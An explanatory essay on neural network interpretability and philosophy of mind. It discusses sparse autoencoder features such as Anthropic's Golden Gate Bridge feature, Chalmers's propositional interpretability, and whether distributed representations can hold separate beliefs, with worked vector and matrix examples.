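# Must Concepts in Neural Networks Be Propositional to Be Found? Distributed Representation and the Search for Features

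## What does it mean to find a concept inside a neural network?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network is doing in terms a person can follow. Engineers specify how a network learns, but they don't specify what it learns, and training leaves them with an enormous collection of unlabelled numbers. Much of the field's work consists of searching those numbers for concepts, such as whatever represents Paris, addition, or a particular bridge in San Francisco inside a language model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) calls this conceptual interpretability. He contrasts it with propositional interpretability, which would recover what a system takes to be true and what it is trying to bring about.

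Searching for something requires some idea of what it looks like. Someone looking for a word in a book knows that words are strings of letters separated by spaces. It is much less clear what a concept looks like in a neural network, and philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether it has to resemble a word in a sentence.

### Units, layers and activation vectors

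A neural network consists of units, or neurons, each of which holds a single number at any moment. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit's value affects another's. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the units' values change with the input. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its values from those of earlier layers.

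A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, every layer adds something to that list. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens; another part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Both write into the same running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, express the step from one layer to the next as

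$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the total after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the total once attention has made its contribution. After the last layer the model converts the total into a prediction of the next token. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is an activation vector.

Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, and three mark a point in a room. Ten thousand numbers mark a point in a space nobody can picture, but the same geometry applies. Two activation vectors can lie near each other or far apart, and a group of neighbouring points forms a region. Researchers most often ask how far a vector extends in a given direction.

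Suppose a layer has only two units and the direction (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to bridges. We score an activation vector for bridges by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of that direction and adding the results. The vector (3, 4) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the vector (4, −3) scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The first unit is more active in the second vector, which scores 0, so using that unit alone to detect bridges would give the wrong answer.

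According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions of this kind. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network also has many more such directions than units. This is possible if the directions are only nearly perpendicular and share units. Barez and colleagues regard the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, and the superposition hypothesis as not yet established for large language models.

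### Probes, dictionaries and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, without changing the network, to detect a concept they have chosen in advance. To build one for the Golden Gate Bridge, they would collect passages that mention the bridge and passages that do not, run both sets through the model, and record the activation vectors $h$ at some layer. They would then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the first set and negative for the second. If the probe also sorts new passages correctly, that layer contains information about the bridge that simple arithmetic can extract, though the model may not use it.

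A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement. It is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a version with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every dictionary item $i$, with negative values set to zero. The second, the decoder, multiplies each item's direction $d_i$ by its strength and adds everything up, together with a constant $b$:

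$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the original vector. The second penalises the total strength of the items in use, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Minimising both together produces a dictionary of directions that recur across many inputs, with only a handful needed for any one input. Researchers call the items features. Training doesn't specify what each feature is about, so people or other language models work that out afterwards from the passages on which it is active. The method has weaknesses, some of which come from assuming that activations are sums of this sort.

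An intervention changes the network's internal state in the middle of a computation. Researchers overwrite part of an activation vector, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with what the model produces without the change. They can strengthen a direction, erase it, or paste in values from a run on a different input. A probe or a dictionary shows only that some internal state correlates with bridges in the text, while an intervention tests whether that state affects the model's output. How much a change in output proves depends heavily on the controls.

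### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known product of these methods dates from May 2024. Templeton, Conerly and their colleagues at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items. On average, fewer than 300 items were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the items in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left around 12 million that were.

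The strongest activations of feature 31,164,353 were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones were on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activations from 0 to 3 for how well the text matched the proposed label, and the strong activations matched consistently. When they fed in the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. A detector for the English name would not have responded to the translations or the photographs. The team could not measure well how reliably the feature is active when the bridge is discussed.

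Features whose directions lay close to this one concerned Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Inspecting single neurons would probably not have revealed much of this. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. Anthropic explained in its plain-language account of the work that each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

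The team then held the feature at ten times its maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally replied that it had none, but now it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic put a version of the altered model online for 24 hours, and its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives examples of the model's responses. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) preserved a recipe in which the cook pours warm chocolate over the bridge.

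This result supports the label, which the researchers had chosen by looking only at where the feature was active. The label correctly predicted what would happen when they switched the feature on in conversations where it had been inactive. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature contributes at ordinary strength.

### Vehicle, content and format

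Philosophers of mind make a standard distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what that state is about or expresses. In the team's finding, the vehicle is a direction in the activation space of one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the content is the Golden Gate Bridge, or something close to it. The two have different properties, so multiplying the vehicle by ten does not change the size of the bridge.

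Researchers use "feature" both for a concept and for the part of a network that represents it. The announcement of the public demonstration introduces features as concepts that activate when the model reads relevant text, then a sentence or two later describes the bridge feature as a specific combination of neurons. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects earlier cases from two influential papers. In a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, features are parts of the network connected by weights, but neurons also recognise "dog related features", which belong to dogs. In a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, a feature is sometimes the colour red or a dog's snout and sometimes a direction in activation space.

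Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the ambiguity conflates two research questions. The first is which contents a model represents, such as whether it has information about real bridges or only about how the word "bridge" behaves in text. The second is which vehicles carry those contents, such as single neurons or directions that cut across many. An experimenter can answer one question without answering the other. It is safer to use "feature" only for the unit that researchers extract, and to treat any statement of its content as a separate claim that needs support.

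Format is the way a vehicle is structured to carry its content. A traveller can learn the same thing from the sentence "the bridge is north of the city" and from a map with the bridge drawn above the city, but the sentence uses words in a grammatical order and the map uses positions on paper. Format matters to the search because it affects what a given tool can extract. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the eye. Signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but using it takes a great deal of further processing. Later in the visual system, a simple linear calculation is enough. A linear probe would therefore fail on the first signal and succeed on the second, even though both contain the information.

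### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Philosophers commonly describe concepts as the building blocks of thoughts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) does in its opening. The thought that birds fly, an example from Shea (2024) in *Concepts*, combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying, and either can also be part of other thoughts. The proposition that birds fly is true or false, but neither concept is true or false by itself. A propositional attitude is a stance toward a proposition, such as believing that the bridge is open, wanting it to be open, or supposing that it is for the sake of argument.

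As Chalmers points out, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even identifying a complete proposition is not enough, because we also need to know the system's attitude toward it. A system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has a war as its goal.

The researchers made the same kind of change to Claude each time, but the model made a claim about its own body, gave advice about a toll, or told a story about a car, depending on the question. A natural reading is that the feature supplied the topic of the bridge, and the rest of the computation determined what the model said about it.

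A feature that is active whenever a passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge might have the content *Golden Gate Bridge*, or it might have the content *this passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge*, which can be true or false. Chalmers notes that a feature researchers labelled as unsafe code may likewise correspond to a proposition, that the code is unsafe, and that one for sycophancy may correspond to a disposition of the model rather than a concept, since one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. He prefers "feature" as the neutral word for all of these. Interpretability researchers tend to use "concept" more loosely. Barez and colleagues apply it to any distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, including units that people have no name for.

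### Three candidate formats

Researchers who say they have found a concept have assumed that it takes a certain form. For the bridge, they assumed a direction that is the same in every context and present to a greater or lesser degree. This is one of several possible forms. In a sentence-like format, a representation has separable parts with their own contents, and the arrangement of the parts determines what the whole means. In a picture-like format, such as a map, relations among the parts of the representation mirror relations among the things it represents. In a distributed format, a pattern over many units carries the content, and each unit also helps carry other contents.

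The three are not mutually exclusive. A network could represent a map of a maze as a pattern over thousands of units, none of which stands for any one corridor. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) recounts that Paul Smolensky showed in 1990 how the vector spaces of early neural networks could be understood in terms of a generative grammar, a system of rules linguists use to build sentences out of parts. So a distributed representation may also have a sentence-like structure, and evidence that the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is spread across many neurons does not by itself count against such a structure.

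## Must an internal concept be propositional to be found?

The Anthropic team found the Golden Gate Bridge feature without asking whether it belonged to any belief, and their method has no separate category for beliefs. So researchers can find at least some things that look very much like concepts without searching for propositions. Chalmers nevertheless argues that interpretability must extend to propositions to explain what AI systems do. He does not claim that networks store what they know in something like sentences, though he is easily read that way, and several objections to his proposal look different once we drop that reading.

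### The argument from explanation

Philosophers attempted something similar for people long before language models existed. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett asked how an observer could work out what someone believes and wants from their behaviour. In 1974, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to derive Karl's beliefs and desires from those facts. Chalmers calls the AI version of this task computational interpretation. It starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task, since nobody knows that much about a brain. The task is more realistic for a neural network, because researchers can read every weight and activation.

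The argument begins with the claim that explaining why a system acted requires knowing its goals and its model of the world. Suppose a chess program moves its queen to f8. One could trace all the arithmetic behind that output and still not know why the program made the move. If we learn that its goal is to win and that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning by that move, we know why. We can also predict that it would have moved elsewhere if it had given f8 a low probability. Chalmers connects goals and models through the principle that a system will act in ways it believes will bring about what it wants. He thinks this principle is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are.

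He adds that goals and models of the world are attitudes to propositions. The program's goal is that it wins this game. Its estimate of 0.8 is the probability it assigns to the proposition that the queen move will lead to a win, since the concept *queen* alone can't be assigned a probability.

A list of a system's concepts doesn't determine which propositions the system represents, as Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans* shows. Adding more concepts, including *not*, won't help, because the list still doesn't record how they are arranged. A list containing *kill*, *protect*, *not*, *humans* and *robots* fits both "protect robots and do not kill humans" and "kill humans and do not protect robots". It also leaves open whether the system is adopting the instruction, reporting it or refusing it. Interpretability researchers must therefore recover both propositions and the system's attitudes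 to them.

That conclusion depends on what one wants to know. Finding concepts is enough to tell whether a model distinguishes Alcatraz from the Presidio. The argument also doesn't imply that propositions have to be found before concepts. Chalmers treats conceptual interpretability as a separate project and calls Anthropic's dictionary an "impressive potential display" of it, though the dictionary has gaps. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own item. He suggests that a running record of active concepts could be a step toward recovering propositions. How to get from that record to propositions is less settled. The 2025 text is a working draft, with notes where Chalmers meant to add a section on methods drawn from philosophical theories of content.

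### Description, content and vehicle

An old kind of thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room warms. When an engineer says that the thermostat registers that the room is at 18 degrees, her *description* is propositional because it uses a whole sentence to specify the thermostat's state. The state's *content* is also propositional, in the sense that it can be true or false. For example, it is false if a warped strip registers 18 degrees in a room that is at 22. But the *vehicle*, the strip itself, isn't structured like a sentence, because no part of it stands for the room while another stands for being at 18 degrees.

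One can make the same three claims about a neural network, and accepting one does not commit anyone to the next. Chalmers argues that researchers should describe networks with propositions, and that networks have states whose contents are propositional in a broad sense. He writes that propositional interpretability does not require a language of thought, in which thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations inside the head. He also allows that a network could have propositional attitudes without being built around them. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, however, argued that networks with distributed storage contain no separate beliefs.

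In Lewis's format for describing Karl's attitudes, each entry records that Karl believes or desires, to some degree and at some time, the proposition that a given sentence expresses. The sentence can be in the interpreter's language and need not occur anywhere in Karl, so describing his attitude with a sentence doesn't imply that he represents it with one. Chalmers adds that an AI system might have attitudes to propositions that no human sentence expresses, in which case researchers would need new notation. They might have to specify the content of a perception mathematically.

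Glauer (2015), in *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations*, distinguishes more sharply between how we describe a mind and how it is structured. He compares attributing a belief to taking a measurement. When we say that a parcel weighs two kilograms, we use a number to pick out a physical state of the parcel, but the parcel doesn't contain the number two. The arithmetic is useful because it mirrors how weights behave, so that two such parcels balance one of four kilograms. Likewise, Glauer argues, we can't infer anything about a mind's structure from the structure of the sentences we use to attribute beliefs to it.

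Glauer discusses a patient, DF, who cannot report the orientation of a slot but can put a card into it. The philosopher Jason Stanley holds that knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way of doing it, that you could do it that way yourself. By that analysis DF has propositional knowledge, even though her grasp of the slot's orientation involves no concept of it. Glauer adds that a state we correctly describe with a proposition need not have propositional content itself. Chalmers seems to want more than a correct description. He expects a complete theory of content, applied to a network's computational states and its environment, to determine which propositions the network has attitudes toward.

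In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers also distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the claim about vehicles. According to the weaker hypothesis, a representation of Biden and a representation of being president can combine into a representation that Biden is president, and the same representation of Biden can recur in the thought that Biden is from Delaware. He finds this plausible and hard to deny for human thought. The stronger hypothesis, which he traces to Jerry Fodor, adds that the mind computes by operating on these representations as unbroken symbols. Chalmers rejects it because computation in most neural networks takes place among units, none of which represents Biden. He considers it arguable that large language models combine structured representations of facts with computation below the level of symbols.

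So he accepts that networks may have sentence-like structure, and only denies that a researcher must assume it. This caution is practical as well as philosophical, because the parts of a representation can be present but hard to recognise. A language model may represent "Biden is president" as a sequence of vectors, one for each word, so that the parts are side by side even though each is a pattern over many units. In other networks, the representations of Biden and president can be intertwined in one pattern, and a search for two neighbouring items would miss them.

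### What the broad notion rules out

Chalmers calls the states he is looking for generalized propositional attitudes. The label lets researchers study what a system represents and pursues without first settling whether it has a mind. He treats that question as a further project, which he calls mentalistic interpretability. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe his proposal as a middle path between two extremes. Sceptics regard attributing beliefs to a language model as a category error, while Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that since language models literally answer questions, they must have the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes.

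If maps and thermostats qualify as propositional, the term may exclude nothing and mean only "carrying information". Chalmers answers that such states represent the world as being a certain way, and can therefore be true or false. A map that puts the Golden Gate Bridge south of San Francisco is wrong about where the bridge is, even if it has no words on it.

A concept of the bridge doesn't meet this condition, because by itself it makes no claim. Neither does a trait such as sycophancy, which can be a fault in a model without being false. Carrying information isn't enough either. Coffee left out overnight reaches room temperature, so its temperature can be used to measure the room's, but coffee that is still warm doesn't misrepresent the temperature of the room.

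The thermostat, unlike the coffee, has a function, and most of the philosophical work lies in explaining that difference. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a frog whose neural state is caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state represented whatever causes it, its content would be *fly or bee*, and it could never be wrong. To count the response to a bee as an error, we need a standard for what the state is supposed to respond to. Evolution might supply that standard for the frog, a designer for the thermostat, and training for a network.

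The broad notion therefore requires a standard of correctness but no particular format. Under this notion, if interpretability must reach propositions, researchers must find out what a system takes to be true and what it is trying to bring about. This demand is more modest than the word "propositional" suggests, and more believable, but it gives no guidance about where in a network to look.

Maps are harder to describe in propositional terms than thermostats. A map that puts a bridge fifty metres too far east is slightly inaccurate, but few travellers would call it false. To judge it true or false, someone has to choose a proposition, such as that the bridge is west of a certain fort, and check the map against it. The person asking therefore does some of the work of dividing the map's content into propositions.

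Format still matters for what a system can do with a content. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, whose account Millière and Buckner summarise, recognise a kind of inference that takes only language-like representations as inputs and follows logical rules. One such rule leads from *p* and *if p then q* to *q*, whatever *p* and *q* are about. Buckner's own threshold is lower and admits practical inferences based on similarity, carried out over something like a mental map. A network could satisfy both Chalmers's condition and Buckner's without being capable of that kind of logical inference.

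### Are propositions the network's units or ours?

Paul and Patricia Churchland have argued since the 1980s that belief and desire are crude categories, part of a prescientific theory of the mind that neuroscience may well replace. Paul Churchland pointed out how little that theory explains about sleep, memory or mental illness. The objection is arguably more serious for AI, since our everyday psychology at least developed around human beings. Chalmers concedes that the categories may be suboptimal, and that regularities in human psychology may not hold for a given AI system. But he doubts that anyone can explain people or machines without notions close to *goal* and *model*. This is something of a retreat, because he still requires goals and models but leaves open whether "belief", which suggests some stability and consistency, is a good name for what researchers will find.

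A more immediate worry is that current ways of mapping features and circuits onto beliefs and desires are too fragile, as Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They want severe tests of behaviour across many realistic contexts. A case that Chalmers discusses shows how such a mapping can fail. Kevin Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J's answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris largely to activations in a middle layer. By altering the relevant layer, researchers can get a model to place the tower in Rome, and even to recommend flying there to see it. Yet the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not produce the Eiffel Tower. Anyone who assumes the edited model believes the tower is in Rome will predict the travel advice correctly but the answer to this prompt wrongly.

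Even an accurate propositional description may leave out something that matters, as one critic objected in an online discussion of Chalmers's paper. Chalmers holds that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q*, for any *q*, in the sense that it is disposed to judge so. Suppose two networks answer yes when asked whether a bridge is open or a ferry is running. The first has stored the information that the bridge is open and applies a general procedure for "or". The second has stored an answer to the whole question. Both count as believing that the bridge is open or the ferry is running. Now suppose the bridge closes, the ferry is not running, and an engineer updates what each network has stored about the bridge. The first network stops answering yes, but the second may continue because nobody has changed its stored answer to the whole question.

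The critic considered counting only the beliefs that a network can derive with little computation, and then asked what beliefs would add to a description of the circuits. Two of Chalmers's suggestions could help answer this. He distinguishes dispositional attitudes, which he locates in the weights, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment, and suggests that researchers might record only the occurrent ones. This removes the endless list of disjunctions but doesn't separate the two networks, which make the same active judgment until the bridge closes. He also suggests recording a system's reasons and mechanisms alongside its attitudes. This does separate the networks, since only one has the open bridge as its reason, but it meets the objection by adding some of the information about mechanism that the critic wanted.

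Another participant in the discussion accepted that networks can represent propositional contents but had seen nothing to suggest that propositions are the natural unit for analyzing networks. People sort much of what they know into statements, so they have an obvious reason to want a network's representations translated into statements, but this is little evidence of what the representations themselves are like. Even a human mental image loses most of what made it an image when it is restated as "I am imagining a picnic table".

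Chalmers replies as an explanatory pluralist, someone who expects most things to have several good explanations. He grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better than one based on propositional attitudes. But people may be unable to follow it, and it may not show why the system acted or may miss generalisations. The networks in the bridge example illustrate both his point and the critic's. Before the closure, a traveller who wants to know whether the networks will report a way across needs to know only what they have in common, which a diagram of their different circuits would obscure.

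Williams and colleagues defend a similar pluralism about how to divide a network into parts. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a single event in a larger mechanism or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither description has to be the real one. Researchers may likewise divide a network in whichever way best serves their explanation, prediction or intervention.

This seems a good answer to the demand that propositions be a network's natural units, but it doesn't make every propositional description acceptable. We could say that the chess program wants to win and believes the queen move will win, or that it wants to lose and believes the move will lose. Both descriptions predict the move, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings fit the same facts. But a fixed formula converts between the temperature scales and the choice of scale doesn't matter, whereas it matters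 a good deal whether a system is trying to win or to lose.

Internal evidence can count against the story that the program wants to lose. Suppose that, over many positions, some state inside the program rises and falls with its actual chances of winning, and the program picks moves that raise that state. If it wants to lose, it must then be systematically mistaken about chess. Most of us would reject that story, but we would be assuming that a system's beliefs are mostly accurate about matters it handles well. Davidson built such an assumption into his account of interpretation and called it charity. No measurement of the network's activations can establish it.

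### What is left for experiments to decide

If the argument from explanation is sound, we cannot learn what a system wants or takes to be true from an inventory of its concepts. Whether a particular network has states with propositional contents is an empirical question. If it does, how it builds them from representations of objects and properties is also an empirical question, which Williams and colleagues list as open. Chalmers thinks a few propositions, perhaps *it is sunny*, could have their own dictionary items, but he rules out that all of them do.

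Experiments could also settle whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents the concept of the bridge or the proposition that the passage is about it. Suppose researchers give the model a passage about the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, which says that visitors often mistake it for the Golden Gate. If the feature represents the concept, it can be strongly active without error, because the passage mentions the Golden Gate. If it represents the proposition, strong activity would be an error, and the model should misidentify the bridge the passage describes. If the model correctly identifies the Lisbon bridge while the feature is strongly active, that would count against the propositional reading. Researchers can run this test only after finding the feature, and they found it without assuming either result.

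## What is a distributed representation, and can it hold separate beliefs?

A network could have states that are true or false without having a separate state for each thing it takes to be true. Most of us would say that someone who believes dogs have fur and fish have gills has two beliefs, and could lose one and keep the other. But a network that answers questions about dogs and fish may use the same weights for both answers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like such a network, people have no beliefs. Their argument depends on what it means for a representation to be distributed.

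### Spread out and superposed

The standard definition comes from connectionism, a movement of the 1980s whose members modelled thought with networks of simple units rather than with explicit symbols and rules. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described a distributed scheme as one in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing and each unit helps to represent many things, unlike a local scheme, in which each unit stands for one thing.

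A representation can meet the first half of that definition and fail the second. A word processor stores each letter of a document as a string of bits, but none of those bits helps to store any other letter. Tim van Gelder drew this distinction in a 1991 essay, *What is the "D" in "PDP"?* (PDP is parallel distributed processing, or connectionism). As LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts, one common sense of "distributed" is only that a representation is extended, or uses many units. Mental images are extended too, and they belong to the tradition that rivals connectionism. Van Gelder wanted a stronger condition, superposition, in which the same resources represent two items. Those resources can be units, if different items are different patterns over the same group of units, or weights, if one set of weights stores several associations. Superposition comes in degrees,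 since items may share all their resources or only some. Interpretability researchers mostly use "superposition" for features that overlap in activations, whereas the argument about beliefs concerns facts that overlap in weights.

An extended representation resists damage because losing one of its many units does little harm. Superposition helps with generalisation, which Hinton and colleagues illustrate with apes. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do. If a network represents the two animals with similar patterns over the same units, any weight change that links chimpanzees to onions will also partly link gorillas to onions, with no extra mechanism. When the items are unrelated, the same effect is called interference. Perpendicular patterns prevent interference, but they also prevent the useful generalisation.

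Hinton and colleagues concluded that a pattern that is not currently active does not exist anywhere in the network. The weights can re-create it, but each weight helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to the place where a particular memory is. This later worried philosophers. Hinton and colleagues nevertheless warned against treating distributed representations as an alternative to semantic networks, the diagrams of labelled concepts and links that psychologists used to model memory, and thought it more fruitful to see them as a way of implementing such schemes. Van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), concluded instead that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with both symbolic and picture-like ones.

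### Two facts in one matrix

A layer with two input units and two output units is enough to show how weights can store superposed facts. It has four weights, which we can write as a matrix $W$, and it computes its output by multiplying the input by $W$. Suppose it has to store two associations:

$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1) \to y_1 = (1, 2), \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1) \to y_2 = (3, 1).$$

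We might think of $x_1$ as the pattern for the Space Needle and $y_1$ as the pattern for Seattle, with $x_2$ and $y_2$ as the Eiffel Tower and Paris. Both inputs have length 1, and they are perpendicular, so $x_1 \cdot x_2 = 0$. To store an association, we multiply each entry of the output by each entry of the input and arrange the products in a grid, written $y x^{T}$. Then we add the two grids:

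$$W = y_1x_1^{T} + y_2x_2^{T} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left weight is one part Space Needle and three parts Eiffel Tower, and the other three are mixtures too. Yet the matrix recalls both facts exactly:

$$Wx_1 = \tfrac12(4-2,\; 3+1) = (1,2), \qquad Wx_2 = \tfrac12(4+2,\; 3-1) = (3,1).$$

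To see why, write out what $W$ does to any input $x$:

$$Wx = (x_1\cdot x)\,y_1 + (x_2\cdot x)\,y_2 .$$

Each stored fact contributes to the output in proportion to how far the input points in the direction of its key. When the input is $x_2$, the Space Needle fact contributes nothing, although every weight that stores it is in use. An input halfway between the two keys, such as (1, 0), produces about 0.71 of each answer, which add up to roughly (2.83, 2.12). This blend counts as generalisation if we wanted one, and as interference otherwise.

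### The argument against beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues' first premise is that we ordinarily take beliefs to be functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active, a cluster of claims they call propositional modularity. Beliefs are discrete in that we can gain or lose them one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. Beliefs are interpretable in that our generalisations about people depend on what they believe. For example, people who think the train will be late if it snows, and then learn that it is snowing, typically conclude that the train will be late.

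An example about Inspector Clouseau illustrates causal activity. The butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, but on the commonsense view there is still a fact about which one he used, or whether he used both.

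The second premise is that nothing in a network fits this description if the network meets three conditions: its weights store information in a widely distributed way, its individual hidden units (those between input and output) have no straightforward meaning, and the researcher offers it as a theory of cognition itself. The last condition excludes networks meant only to show how a brain might implement some other theory, such as one based on semantic networks.

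The third premise is a criterion for when a new theory shows that the things in an old one don't exist. Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's account of the planets without denying that planets exist. But physicists concluded that caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, didn't exist, because nothing in the new theory resembled it closely enough. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would be rejected as caloric was, though they admit that such decisions are always judgement calls. They conclude that if networks of this kind are the best account of human memory, there are no beliefs. They don't argue that the networks are the best account, and they expect some readers to reject connectionism because of the argument.

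They built a small network to illustrate the second premise. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units coded the subject of a proposition and the other eight coded its predicate. They trained it on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Adding this proposition to a semantic network would add one node and its links, but the weights of Networks A and B differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition.

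This comparison gave them a second argument. One could train any number of such networks to judge that dogs have fur, each on a slightly different list. Described in terms of weights and units, the networks would share no property that could appear in a scientific law. A connectionist psychology would therefore not treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, although common sense does.

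### Is a superposed fact inseparable?

The second premise moves from the claim that every weight serves many propositions to the claim that no state of the network represents just one. The small matrix is a counterexample to that step. Subtract the grid that stored the Space Needle fact:

$$W - y_1x_1^{T} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four weights have changed. The input $x_1$ now produces (0, 0), and $x_2$ still produces (3, 1). The matrix has lost one of its two facts and kept the other, as Henry did after his nap. We can also answer the question about Clouseau here, since only the Eiffel Tower fact affects the output for $x_2$, and both facts affect the output for (1, 0). Each fact is a discrete item stored as a pattern across all the weights, so inspecting the weights one at a time would miss it.

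Ramsey and colleagues considered a similar objection. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, yet someone who knew the system well enough could erase only that sentence. Networks might have a hidden code of the same sort. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument, but said their critics had to show that one was likely. The matrix shows only that heavy superposition is compatible with such a code. Trained networks may be less orderly than the matrix, for two reasons.

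Facts can overlap too much to separate. A layer with two input units has room for only two perpendicular keys, and its outputs for those two determine its output for every other input. Removing the Space Needle fact therefore changes the response to (1, 0) from about (2.83, 2.12) to (2.12, 0.71). The overlap is much greater in Network A, whose sixteen input codes span only six dimensions, so many of them are combinations of others. The code for "Cats have legs" is the code for "Cats have fur", minus "Dogs have fur", plus "Dogs have legs". Network A was not trained on "Cats have legs" but correctly classified it as true. The same overlap means that any change to the first set of weights that alters the hidden units' response to one trained proposition also alters their response to at least one other, even if the change is too small to reverse a true-or-false classification. Ramsey and colleagues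 were therefore probably right about this network.

Overlap also makes it hard to add facts. New learning can destroy old learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) attributed this problem directly to the overlap of distributed representations and argued that reducing the overlap would reduce the forgetting.

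The other difficulty is that the weights don't determine which facts they store. Storing the association of (1, 0) with $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(4, 3)$ and that of (0, 1) with $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-2, 1)$ would give the same four numbers in $W$. We prefer the description in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$ because we know that the layer receives those inputs, which the weights alone don't show.

Researchers also have to establish case by case how distributed a trained network is. In an experiment described by LibreTexts, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem and then disabled its 16 hidden units one at a time. The damage was more severe and specific when the disabled unit had a more local role. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) finds evidence that small parts of language models handle single grammatical constructions,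 alongside more distributed processing.

### Tracing and editing facts in language models

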